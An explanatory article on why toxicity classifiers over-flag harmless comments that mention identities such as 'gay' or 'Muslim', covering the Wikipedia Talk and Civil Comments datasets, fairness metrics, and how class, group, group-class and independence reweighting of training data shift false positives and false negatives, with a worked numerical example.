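# Balancing identity groups and labels in the training data of toxicity classifiers

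## Why toxicity classifiers make more mistakes on comments that mention identities

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely people are to find an online comment rude or abusive. News sites, forums and social media platforms use these classifiers because they receive more comments than their staff can read. Developers train the models on large collections of web comments that people have rated. Words such as "gay", "Black" and "Muslim" often appear more in the toxic comments in these collections than in the harmless ones, so the trained classifier tends to flag harmless comments that contain them. One way developers try to reduce these errors is to discard, repeat or reweight training comments so that every identity group (the comments that mention a given identity) counts equally, or so that the toxic and non-toxic comments within each group also count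 equally.

### From a score to a decision

The classifier takes the text of a comment, usually without the conversation around it, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A site picks a threshold, say 0.7, treats every comment that scores above it as toxic, and decides what to do with those comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, imagined a model that scores comments with the word "gay" above the threshold whether or not they are toxic. If a site deletes every comment above the threshold, people there will struggle to discuss topics that require the word. If moderators instead read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments with "gay" appear sooner and other comments appear later. Because the effect on people depends on how a site uses the model, Dixon and colleagues use "unintended bias"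 for the model and "unfairness" for what its use does to people.

For most of the past decade, the standard classifier was Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it peaked at 500 million requests a day and that its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on December 31, 2026, with no new usage requests accepted after February 2026 and no direct help for users who have to move to another service.

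Researchers relied on Perspective as heavily as publishers did. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that used it to filter training text for language models. If Perspective flagged a harmless comment about gay people, the filter kept that comment out of the training data. Many studies also turned its scores into yes-or-no labels without reporting the thresholds. Jigsaw had normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, so a score of 0.7 did not mean a 70% chance of toxicity on a real site.

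It now has several alternatives. Detoxify is an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public datasets. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight language models that take a written content policy along with the text. OpenAI's free moderation service gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment and hate, plus an overall flag. OpenAI advises developers to use these scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

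The problem with identity mentions has persisted beyond the system that made it known. Detoxify's documentation warns of bias towards vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says that the company's model may be biased towards some demographic attributes because such bias is common in training data. OpenAI partly addressed this by writing artificial sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which is hateful when the subject is a group of people and safe when it is a blanket.

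### Two collections of rated comments

Much of the research on this problem uses two public datasets. The older one comes from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors argue about articles. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) extracted 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015 and paid crowd workers to rate 115,737 of them for personal attacks, with at least ten raters per comment. Only 0.9% of a random sample were attacks, which is very little to train a classifier on, so they added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. Attacks made up 16.9% of the added comments and 11.7% of the combined dataset. The toxic share of such a dataset therefore depends partly on how the comments were sampled, and it affects any classifier trained on them.

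A later companion release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, provided toxicity labels for Talk page comments, again from several raters per comment. In the copy that the software library TensorFlow distributes, a comment counts as toxic if the majority of its raters labeled it toxic. Dixon and colleagues trained on 127,820 Talk page comments and tested on another 31,866, of which 9.6% were toxic. They defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the raters' instructions were a little looser, and a comment needed only to be rude or likely to have that effect.

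Civil Comments, the larger dataset, is named after a commenting platform that closed in 2017 and left about two million public comments as an open archive, according to Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*. Jigsaw paid for the ratings. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and that each comment's label is the fraction of raters who found it toxic. Researchers usually count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters found it so, which makes 8% of the 1,804,875 comments toxic.

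The cutoff between toxic and non-toxic hides a lot of disagreement among raters. A comment that five out of ten raters called toxic and one that four called toxic get opposite labels. For the personal-attack ratings on Wikipedia, Wulczyn and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the errors later counted against a classifier are on comments that closely divided the raters.

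Civil Comments became the usual testing ground because of a second round of rating. Raters marked which genders, sexual orientations, religions, races and disabilities the text refers to in about 450,000 comments, a quarter of the total. The rest have no identity labels. Jigsaw had picked some of the labeled comments with a model that detects identity content, so they mention identities more often than comments on the platform do. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models on data unlike their average training example, turned the labeled comments into a standard test with eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

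These labels record which identities a comment mentions, not who wrote it. A slur against Muslims belongs to the Muslim group whatever its author's religion, while a Muslim's complaint about parking does not. The training comment "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" falls into two groups because it mentions both. Koh and colleagues note that grouping by content suits anonymous forums, where nobody knows the authors. But it can miss errors that depend on how people write. Hartmann and colleagues cite several studies in which Perspective and academic classifiers flagged African-American English too often. A comment in the dialect need not mention any identity, so a classifier could have equal error rates across all eight groups and still flag the dialect too often.

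### How uneven data turn into false positives

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each occurs in toxic comments and in all comments on Talk pages. "Gay" occurs in 3% of the toxic comments and in 0.5% of all comments. Since 9.6% of all comments are toxic, these frequencies imply that more than half of the comments containing the word are toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5% ≈ 58%). The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other terms. The results are rough because the published frequencies are rounded.

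| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Implied toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

The skew varies widely between identity terms. "Atheist" shows none, and "heterosexual" and "bisexual" were slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall. In Civil Comments, 28.4% of comments that mention homosexual people are toxic, compared with 15.0% for men, 13.7% for women and 8% for the whole dataset. The rate is also high for comments about heterosexual people, at 22.8%, though there are only 1,291 of them. Borkan and colleagues suggest several possible sources for such differences: who comments online, the prejudices of raters, and how comments were chosen for rating. They do not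 try to estimate how much each contributes.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model's parameters to make the average loss over the training comments as small as possible:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a comment, yᵢ is 1 if it is toxic and 0 if not, f(xᵢ) is the model's score and n is the number of comments. The loss ℓ is typically the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Every comment has the same weight in this average, regardless of any identities it mentions.

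The effect is easiest to see in a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word and converts the total into a probability. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight of "gay" is the sum of f(xᵢ) − yᵢ over the comments that contain the word, divided by n. Training therefore raises the weight as long as those comments are toxic more often than the model predicts, and stops when the predicted and actual rates match. If the other four words in "I am a gay man" are about as common in toxic as in non-toxic comments, only "gay" is evidence of toxicity. Before accounting for "gay", the odds of toxicity are 9.6 to 90.4, or about 0.11. The word is roughly 13 times as frequent in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones (3% against 0.23%), which raises the odds to about 1.4 and the probability to 58%, so at a threshold of 0.5 the site flags the sentence.

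Dixon and colleagues used convolutional neural networks, which can take neighbouring words into account and so could in principle tell an insult from a description. Their models still gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. They explain that the data gave the networks too little reason to learn the difference, and the counts support this. About 640 of the 127,820 training comments contain "gay", and by the estimate above some 270 of those are harmless, or roughly one in 470 of all training comments. A model can get most of these harmless comments wrong and barely change its average loss. The shortness of "I am a gay man" makes the problem worse, because toxic comments also tend to be short.

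In these data, comments that contain the identity term are more often toxic, so a model makes fewer errors on average if it uses the term to predict toxicity. More training on the same comments therefore will not stop the model from relying on the term. That requires changing the data or the weights. Dixon and colleagues added harmless text that contains the affected terms.

### Counting the errors

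Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these mistakes. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) reminded the participants in their study that if about 90% of comments are harmless, a classifier that labels every comment "non-toxic" is right about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore count harmless comments labeled toxic separately from toxic comments labeled non-toxic.

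A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses. Koh and colleagues trained one of their Civil Comments classifiers with a method that holds down whichever is larger, the average loss on toxic comments or the average loss on non-toxic ones. Its false-positive rate was 27.8% for comments that mention Black people and 7.4% for those that mention Christians, a gap of 20.4 percentage points. Its false-negative rate was 20.4% for comments that mention Black people and 30.8% for those that mention Christians, a gap of 10.4 points in the opposite direction. This pattern would be expected if comments that mention Black people receive higher scores whether or not they are toxic, because a single threshold would then produce more false positives and fewer false negatives in that group.

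Each error rate corresponds to a different harm. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) point out that missed toxic text may leave people feeling threatened or disrespected, while a false alarm can amount to censorship, which is worst when it removes minority voices from a conversation. They use the larger of the two gaps to measure how far a classifier is from "equalized odds", where both error rates are the same for all groups. For the pair of groups above, this measure would be 20.4 points, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the larger gap is in missed toxic text or in false alarms.

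People who build classifiers disagree about whether it is worse to flag harmless comments or to miss toxic ones. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 24 practitioners to choose one of three toxicity classifiers for a social media site. After seeing only overall results, 88% chose the standard model, most of them because it caught the most toxic comments. "We would rather overpredict toxicity than underpredict," one wrote. Another preferred to miss some toxic posts. After they saw results for each identity group, half chose a model constrained to have similar accuracy across groups, and 42% chose the standard one.

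With dozens of identity terms, a list of pairwise gaps becomes unwieldy. Dixon and colleagues instead took the distance between each term's rate and the overall rate and added up the distances:

False-positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false-positive rate on the whole test set, and FPRₜ is the rate on comments with term t. If the overall rate is 10% and three terms have rates of 10%, 25% and 5%, the false-positive equality difference is 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. It measures silenced speech, but a term whose comments the classifier flags too rarely adds as much to the sum as one whose comments it flags too often. The false-negative equality difference has the same form and measures missed abuse. The sum also grows with the number of terms. Dixon and colleagues reported 74.13 for their ordinary model, which cannot come from one training run, because they tested about 50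 terms and each can add at most 1. They trained each model ten times, so the figure is probably the total over all ten runs, which would make the average difference about 15 percentage points per term.

All these measures depend on the threshold. To avoid this, Borkan and colleagues started from the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-toxic ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Their three variants of the AUC differ in where the two comments come from. The examples below are for the word "homosexual" and come from their test of an early version of Perspective on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates with 50 identity terms.

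- Subgroup AUC takes both comments from the identity group. Perspective scored 0.98: among sentences with "homosexual", it ranked a toxic one above a harmless one 98% of the time. A low value means that the model cannot tell abuse from ordinary talk within the group, so any threshold will silence some people, let some abuse through, or both.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from outside the group with non-toxic comments from inside it. Perspective scored 0.43, so a harmless sentence with "homosexual" outranked a toxic sentence about someone else more often than not. A low value is a sign of silenced speech.
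- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic comments from outside the group with toxic ones from inside it. Perspective scored 1.00, practically no mistakes. A low value is a sign of missed abuse.

"Background" means every comment outside the group, including those that mention other identities. A group's base rate does not distort any of the variants, because each one fixes where the toxic and non-toxic comments come from. Pinned AUC, an earlier measure from Dixon and colleagues, mixed a group's comments with an equal number from the whole dataset. Its inventors later found that it shifts with the base rate.

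The Perspective figures show why all three metrics are needed. The classifier looked excellent when tested only on sentences about homosexual people. The problem appeared only when those sentences were ranked together with all the others, as they are when one threshold applies to everything. On real comments from the Civil Comments data, Borkan and colleagues found lower and more uneven values, but harmless comments about identities again tended to score too high, especially those about Black, homosexual and Jewish people.

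A shift in a group's scores changes an AUC only if it changes how comments rank against each other. In one simulated example, a group's scores were all somewhat too high, but BPSN AUC stayed at 0.99 because the group's harmless comments still ranked below nearly all toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap to detect such shifts. It is one half minus the probability that a toxic comment from outside the group scores higher than a toxic one from inside it, and a matching version covers non-toxic comments. Zero means no overall shift, and +0.5 means the group's comments always score higher. The simulated group's gap was 0.42. A site may never notice such a shift if its threshold lies between the harmless and the toxic scores, but it would if its threshold were very low or very high.

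Koh and colleagues went back to a fixed threshold because, in their view, subgroup AUC can mislead by assuming that a site could set a separate threshold for each group. They split each of the eight identity groups by label, for instance into toxic and non-toxic comments that mention Muslims, and computed the accuracy in each of the sixteen resulting cells. Without this split, two groups could have the same accuracy even if the classifier's errors were mostly harmless comments flagged as toxic in one group and mostly toxic comments missed in the other. The lowest of the sixteen accuracies is the worst-group accuracy. After ordinary training, a classifier was right on 92.2% of all test comments but on only 56.0% in its worst cell, averaged over five training runs.

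Worst-group accuracy can be low because a classifier flags harmless comments or because it misses toxic ones, and the label of the worst group shows which. Here the problem was missed toxic comments, not the wrongful flagging that "I am a gay man" illustrates. Among the weakest groups were toxic comments that mention other religions, where the classifier was right 57.4% of the time and so missed more than two in five. Toxic comments are a small minority of the data, and ordinary training gave lower accuracy on them than on non-toxic comments overall. A classifier can therefore flag harmless comments about some identities far too readily and still have its highest error rates on toxic comments.

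## What each balancing scheme does to the training data

Ordinary training gives every comment the same weight, so the model learns most from whatever is most common in the data. A balancing scheme multiplies the loss on each comment by a weight that depends on the comment's label and identity group:

(1/n) · Σᵢ w(yᵢ, zᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the identity group of comment i, and w is the weight. A comment with a weight of 2 has the same effect on this average as two copies of it would. To set the weights, a developer decides what share of the training data each cell (each pairing of group and label) should have, and divides that by the cell's current share. Each comment in a cell that makes up 5% of the data and should make up 25% gets a weight of 5. Weights set this way average 1 over the dataset.

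The schemes differ only in the target share for each combination of identity group and label, and none of them changes the text of the comments within a combination. If the harmless comments about Muslims in a dataset are mostly about terrorism, a higher weight makes those comments count for more, but the model still gets few harmless comments about Muslims that discuss food or football.

This section uses the Civil Comments training data as an example. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) merged the eight identities of the WILDS version into one group, so each of the 269,038 comments falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it mentions any of those identities and whether it is toxic. Background comments mention none of the eight identities, and the base rate is the share of a group's comments that are toxic.

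| | Non-toxic | Toxic | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity mentioned | 90,337 | 17,784 | 108,121 | 16.4% |
| Background | 148,186 | 12,731 | 160,917 | 7.9% |
| All comments | 238,523 | 30,515 | 269,038 | 11.3% |

The odds of toxicity (toxic comments divided by non-toxic ones) are about 0.20 for comments that mention an identity and 0.09 for the rest, a ratio of 2.3. This odds ratio is a convenient measure of the link between identity and label because it does not depend on how many comments each group or label has.

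### Balancing labels or groups on their own

Class balance gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal total weight. In other words, it equalises P(Y), the distribution of labels:

w = 1 / (2 · P(y)) = n / (2 · n_y)

Here n_y is the number of comments with label y. Every toxic comment gets a weight of 4.41 and every harmless one 0.56, so developers can use the scheme without knowing which comments mention an identity. Half of the weighted data are then toxic. The base rates rise to 60.6% for identity comments and 40.2% for background comments, which widens the gap between them from 8.5 to 20.4 percentage points. The odds ratio between identity and toxicity stays at 2.3.

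Class balancing also changes how much weight each group gets. Identity comments make up 40.2% of the data but 58.3% of the toxic comments, so class balancing raises their share of the total weight to 48.1%. This brings the two groups closer to equal weight in this data, but class balancing can also move them further from it. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a quarter of the data are positive, and one group contains all the positive examples and a third of the negative ones. That group makes up half of the data before class balancing and two thirds after it.

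Group balance gives each of the K identity groups equal total weight, so it equalises P(Z), the distribution of groups:

w = 1 / (K · P(z)) = n / (K · n_z)

With two groups, the weights are 1.24 for identity comments and 0.84 for background comments. Toxic and harmless comments in the same group have the same weight, so the base rates stay at 16.4% for identity and 7.9% for background. The toxic share of the whole dataset rises only from 11.3% to 12.2%, because identity comments now count for half of the data instead of 40%.

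This scheme helps when a model has seen too little text about a group, but it doesn't correct a skew in that group's labels, however large the weights. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) report in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* that 868 of the 159,686 comments in the Wikipedia Talk page data contain "gay", and that 57.4% of those 868 are labeled toxic. If a developer balanced comments with the word against comments without it, each of the 868 would get a weight of 92. Together they would make up half of the weighted data, and 57.4% of that half would still be labeled toxic.

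### Breaking the link between identity and label

Independence weighting removes the skew and leaves everything else about the mix of comments as it was. It comes from research on hiring and lending, where the groups consist of people and not of texts that mention them. The usual reference is Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, though the two had already proposed the method, with Mykola Pechenizkiy, at a workshop in 2009. They call it reweighing. They wanted training data in which both groups have the same rate of positive decisions and the overall rate stays the same. Another of their methods reaches that goal by switching the labels of borderline cases, and they considered reweighing less intrusive because it leaves every label alone. The weight is

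w = P(y) · P(z) / P(y, z)

Each cell's weight is the share of the data it would have if label and group were statistically independent, divided by the share it actually has. Kamiran and Calders illustrate this with ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women were accepted. Since half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, accepted women would make up 30% of the data if label and group were independent. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, accepted men 0.75, and the one rejected man 2. After weighting, both groups have an acceptance rate of 60%.

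If label and group were independent in the Civil Comments data, the identity group would contain 12,263 toxic comments, 5,521 fewer than it does. The scheme therefore shifts the weight of 5,521 comments from toxic to harmless comments in the identity group, and the same amount from harmless to toxic comments in the background group. The weights are mild, between 0.69 and 1.43, and the weighted share of toxic comments becomes 11.3% in both groups.

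These weights are more extreme for a term with a stronger skew. Zhang and colleagues weighted toxicity data by Q(y)/P(y|z), where P(y|z) is the share of group z with label y and Q(y) is the share of that label the developer wants in every group. If Q(y) is the actual share in the whole dataset, this is Kamiran and Calders's weight. On the Talk pages, a toxic comment with "gay" would get 9.6/57.4 = 0.17 and a harmless one 90.4/42.6 = 2.12, so each harmless one counts almost 13 times as much as a toxic one. A developer could also set Q(y) to one half, which makes every group half toxic without changing how much each group counts. The method is easy to apply to ordinary datasets because AIF360, a toolkit of fairness methods, includes a function, attributed to Kamiran and Calders, that computes a weight for each combination of group and label.

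Conditional balance makes the groups equal within each label, so that half of the toxic comments and half of the harmless ones mention an identity. It equalises P(Z|Y), the distribution of groups given the label:

w = 1 / (K · P(z|y)) = n_y / (K · n_yz)

Here n_yz is the number of comments in the cell. As with independence weighting, the toxic share stays at 11.3% overall and becomes 11.3% in both groups, but the identity group now counts for half of the data. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) adapted the scheme from computer vision in *Balancing out Bias*, and also proposed a variant that equalises the groups only within the label that benefits people, such as getting the job. They grouped texts by author, but the same formula works when comments are grouped by whether they mention an identity. For a comment, the label that benefits people is presumably "non-toxic", because sites leave such comments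 up. Non-toxic comments would then get a weight of 1.32 in the identity group and 0.80 in the other group, and toxic comments would keep a weight of 1. This would narrow the gap in toxic share to 13.0% in the identity group against 9.6% in the other.

Group-class balance gives every cell the same total weight. It equalises P(Y,Z), the joint distribution of label and group:

w = 1 / (2K · P(y, z)) = n / (2K · n_yz)

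Each of the four cells then counts for a quarter of the data, and each group is half toxic. If the labels are already evenly split, the result is the same as that of conditional balance. If they are not, the largest weights go to the rarest cells. Han and colleagues warn that this makes the scheme highly sensitive to the size of the smallest groups. Here are the weights of all five schemes for the four cells:

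| Scheme | Identity, non-toxic | Identity, toxic | Background, non-toxic | Background, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Class balance | 0.56 | 4.41 | 0.56 | 4.41 |
| Group balance | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Conditional balance | 1.32 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Group-class balance | 0.74 | 3.78 | 0.45 | 5.28 |
| Independence weighting | 1.06 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.43 |

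And this is the mix of comments that results from them:

| Scheme | Toxic share, all comments | Toxic share, identity | Toxic share, background | Identity group's share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.3% | 16.4% | 7.9% | 40.2% |
| Class balance | 50% | 60.6% | 40.2% | 48.1% |
| Group balance | 12.2% | 16.4% | 7.9% | 50% |
| Conditional balance | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 50% |
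| Group-class balance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Independence weighting | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 40.2% |

Schrouff and colleagues point out that neither class balance nor group balance makes label and group independent. The other three schemes do, because they give both groups the same share of toxic examples. A mention of an identity therefore no longer predicts the label.

Group-class balance nearly quadruples the weight of toxic comments that mention an identity, while independence weighting cuts it by almost a third. The group-class weight for any cell is the product of the weights for independence, class balance and group balance, which for these comments is 0.69 × 4.41 × 1.24 ≈ 3.8. The independence factor lowers their weight to correct for the skew, but the class-balance factor raises it far more because toxic comments are rare overall.

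Both schemes give a toxic comment that mentions an identity less weight than a toxic background comment. Compared with a harmless comment about the same identity, the toxic comment gets about two thirds of the weight under independence weighting and five times the weight under group-class balance. A developer who wants fewer false alarms might therefore choose a different scheme from one who wants to miss less abuse, though both would say they had "balanced" the data.

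### What papers mean by "group-balanced"

The names above are not standard, and the most common phrase in the literature, "balancing groups", is also the most misleading. Idrissi and colleagues define a group as a combination of class and attribute, so toxic comments that mention an identity are one group and harmless comments that mention one are another. When they balance groups, they equalise all four combinations, which is group-class balance. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) define groups the same way.

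A "group-balanced" subset of the Civil Comments data, as these papers use the term, is half toxic. A subset with equal numbers of identity and background comments, drawn without regard to the label, would be about 12% toxic and would still have the original skew, so a good result with the first subset is not evidence that the second would work. The quickest way to tell which scheme a paper used is to check whether toxic and harmless comments about the same identity got different weights.

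"Joint balance" is also ambiguous. Han and colleagues use it for equal cells. Schrouff and colleagues define a jointly balanced distribution by the independence weight, P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y,Z), but list equal cells as one way of producing it. Equal cells make label and group independent, but they match that definition only if the data were already evenly split by label and by group. In Civil Comments, equal cells make the data 50% toxic, while the independence weight keeps it at 11.3%.

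### Weighting, sampling and discarding

There are three ways to implement any of these schemes. The most direct is to multiply the loss by the weight, as in the formula at the start. The model still trains on every comment once per pass. Only the ratios between the weights affect which model has the lowest loss, so papers scale the weights differently. LaBonte and colleagues give the larger class a weight of 1 and multiply the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes, which for these counts is 7.8. This is equivalent to using weights of 4.41 and 0.56.

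Very small cells can get extreme weights. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) sorted 160,000 Civil Comments training examples into cells by label and first identity mentioned. It used the group-class weight but capped it at 50 so that rare cells would not dominate training. With twenty cells, for example, the cap would apply to any cell with fewer than 160 comments. Such a cell would count for more than in ordinary training, but for less than the equal share the uncapped weight would give it.

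A developer can instead leave the loss unchanged and vary how often each comment appears in training. For group-class balance, the training program picks one of the four cells at random with equal probability, then draws a comment from that cell with replacement. Over 269,038 draws, each toxic background comment is drawn 5.3 times on average, while about 64% of the harmless background comments are never drawn. Kamiran and Calders suggested sampling for learning methods that cannot use weights. They also tried a less even version that duplicates or removes the examples that are hardest for a preliminary model to classify. Applied to toxicity data, this version would remove the toxic identity comments that look least clearly toxic and repeat the harmless identity comments that look most like abuse.

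LaBonte and colleagues note that loss weights and sampling are equivalent in expectation, but their effects on individual training steps can differ considerably. Neural networks learn from small batches of comments, and a batch of 16 drawn from the original data has a 46% chance of containing no toxic background comments. With loss weights, these comments are therefore missing from many batches, and each has a weight of 5.28 when it appears. Balanced sampling includes an average of four per batch, each with an ordinary weight.

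The third option is to discard comments until the cells have the right proportions. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure for equal cells, which keeps the whole of the smallest cell and draws the same number of examples at random from each of the others. Every remaining comment then has the same weight, so developers can train the classifier as usual. They usually draw the subset once, before training starts. In Civil Comments the smallest cell has 12,731 comments, so equal cells leave 4 × 12,731 = 50,924 of the 269,038 comments, or 19%. Harmless background comments lose the largest share, with about one in twelve remaining.

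When a scheme is applied by discarding comments, the number left is n divided by the scheme's largest weight. Class balance leaves 61,030 comments, independence weighting about 188,000 and group balance 216,242. These totals don't show how much each cell loses. Class balance keeps all the toxic comments but only 13% of the harmless ones, which cuts the harmless comments that mention an identity from 90,337 to about 11,600. LaBonte and colleagues warn about this effect when a cell is already rare within the larger class. In their example, a set of bird photographs has more land birds than water birds, but few of the land birds appear against water. Balancing the classes by discarding cuts those few photographs to less than a third of their original number. The equivalent in toxicity data would be harmless comments about a seldom-mentioned identity, which a classifier needs in order to learn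 that the identity is not an insult.

The methods can also be combined. LaBonte and colleagues discard part of the larger class, then use sampling to even out the remaining difference. This keeps more of the larger class than full discarding does and repeats the smaller class less often than sampling alone. The names are again confusing, because Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" for changes in the sampling and Surana uses it for weights on the loss.

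A developer can balance a small held-out set instead of all the training data. In deep feature reweighting, a method Hill and colleagues studied, the developer first trains the network on the full dataset as usual. The developer then freezes everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of a comment into a score, and fits a new last layer on a held-out set with equal cells. For Civil Comments, Hill and colleagues took the held-out comments from half of the validation set. Only the held-out comments need identity labels, so this method is much cheaper when raters would otherwise have to mark identities in the whole training set.

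## How balancing moves false positives and false negatives

Weights change a classifier's errors by changing its scores. A short calculation gives the exact change for an ideal classifier, one with unlimited training data that can represent any relation between text and label and can detect from the text whether a comment mentions an identity. No real classifier meets these conditions, but the ideal case separates the effect of the weights from the effects of scarce data or a weak model.

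### How weights shift the scores

Consider all comments with the same wording. Raters disagree and conversations differ, so only a share q of these comments is toxic. They all belong to the same group z, because the wording determines the group. If the classifier gives them the score f, their average weighted loss is

−[w(1,z) · q · log f + w(0,z) · (1 − q) · log(1 − f)]

Here w(1,z) is the weight of a toxic comment in group z, and w(0,z) is the weight of a harmless one. The loss is smallest where its slope with respect to f is zero, which happens when

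f / (1 − f) = [w(1,z) / w(0,z)] · q / (1 − q)

Without weights, the best score is simply q. With weights, the odds of toxicity grow or shrink by the ratio of the two weights. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition:

log-odds of f = log-odds of q + log[w(1,z) / w(0,z)]

Weighted training adds a constant to the log-odds of every comment in a group. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, proved a matching result for equal cells. A classifier maximises average accuracy over the cells if it subtracts the logarithm of the cell's share of the data from the ordinary score for each label. The proof assumes that each example has only one attribute value, which the input determines.

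Group balance gives every comment in a group the same weight, whether toxic or harmless. The ratio of toxic to harmless weights is therefore 1, its logarithm is 0, and the ideal classifier's scores do not change. The scheme can help only when data or model capacity is limited, and even then the effect may be small. For example, if a model cannot tell the groups apart and their comments otherwise look alike, group balance adds only 0.08 to the model's log-odds in the Civil Comments data, because it raises the overall toxic share slightly.

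Han and colleagues found a similarly weak effect when predicting people's professions from biographies. Balancing men and women in the training data reduced the gap between them in how often the classifier recognised each profession, from 16.0 to 15.6 points. Accuracy stayed at 82.3%.

The other schemes do shift the scores. For the Civil Comments counts in the previous section, the shifts are:

- Class balance adds 2.06 to the log-odds of every comment, whatever its group.
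- Group-class balance adds 1.63 for comments that mention an identity and 2.45 for background comments.
- Independence weighting subtracts 0.43 for comments that mention an identity and adds 0.40 for background comments. Conditional balance has the same effect because its weights have the same ratios.

Group-class balance and independence weighting both lower the scores of identity comments by 0.83 relative to background comments. This is the logarithm of 2.3, the odds ratio between identity and toxicity, so both schemes exactly cancel the advantage the classifier got from using the identity. The only difference is that group-class balance also raises every score by 2.06, as class balance does. A site can undo this common shift by raising its threshold, but no single threshold can undo the relative shift of 0.83.

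### A worked example

An invented example shows how these shifts affect error rates. Suppose that everything in a comment apart from its mention of an identity is summarized by one number, s, which measures how abusive the comment looks. In both groups, s is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for non-toxic comments and 2 for toxic ones. The comment counts come from the Civil Comments training data.

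For these two distributions, the evidence contributes 2s − 2 to the log-odds. The classifier adds the log-odds of the group's base rate, which are −1.63 for identity comments and −2.45 for background comments, and any shift from the weights. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags a comment if the total is above zero. After ordinary training, it flags identity comments when s exceeds 1.81 and background comments when s exceeds 2.23, so a comment that mentions an identity doesn't have to look as abusive to be flagged.

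| Training scheme | False-positive rate, identity | False-positive rate, background | False-negative rate, identity | False-negative rate, background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training or group balance | 3.5% | 1.3% | 43% | 59% | 92.5% |
| Class balance | 21.6% | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% | 84.6% |
| Group-class balance | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Independence weighting or conditional balance | 2.1% | 2.1% | 51% | 51% | 92.3% |

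Group-class balance and independence weighting both close the gaps completely, but they affect people who write about identities very differently. Group-class balance raises the number of harmless identity comments that the classifier flags from about 3,200 to 14,300. A developer who adopted it to stop false alarms on comments with words like "gay" would get far more of them, though no longer at a higher rate than for other comments. In return, the number of toxic identity comments that the classifier misses falls from 7,600 to 2,800.

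With independence weighting, the classifier produces about 1,230 fewer false positives on identity comments but 1,520 more false negatives. On background comments, it produces 1,230 more false positives and 1,000 fewer false negatives. Altogether, it makes about 500 more errors on 269,038 comments.

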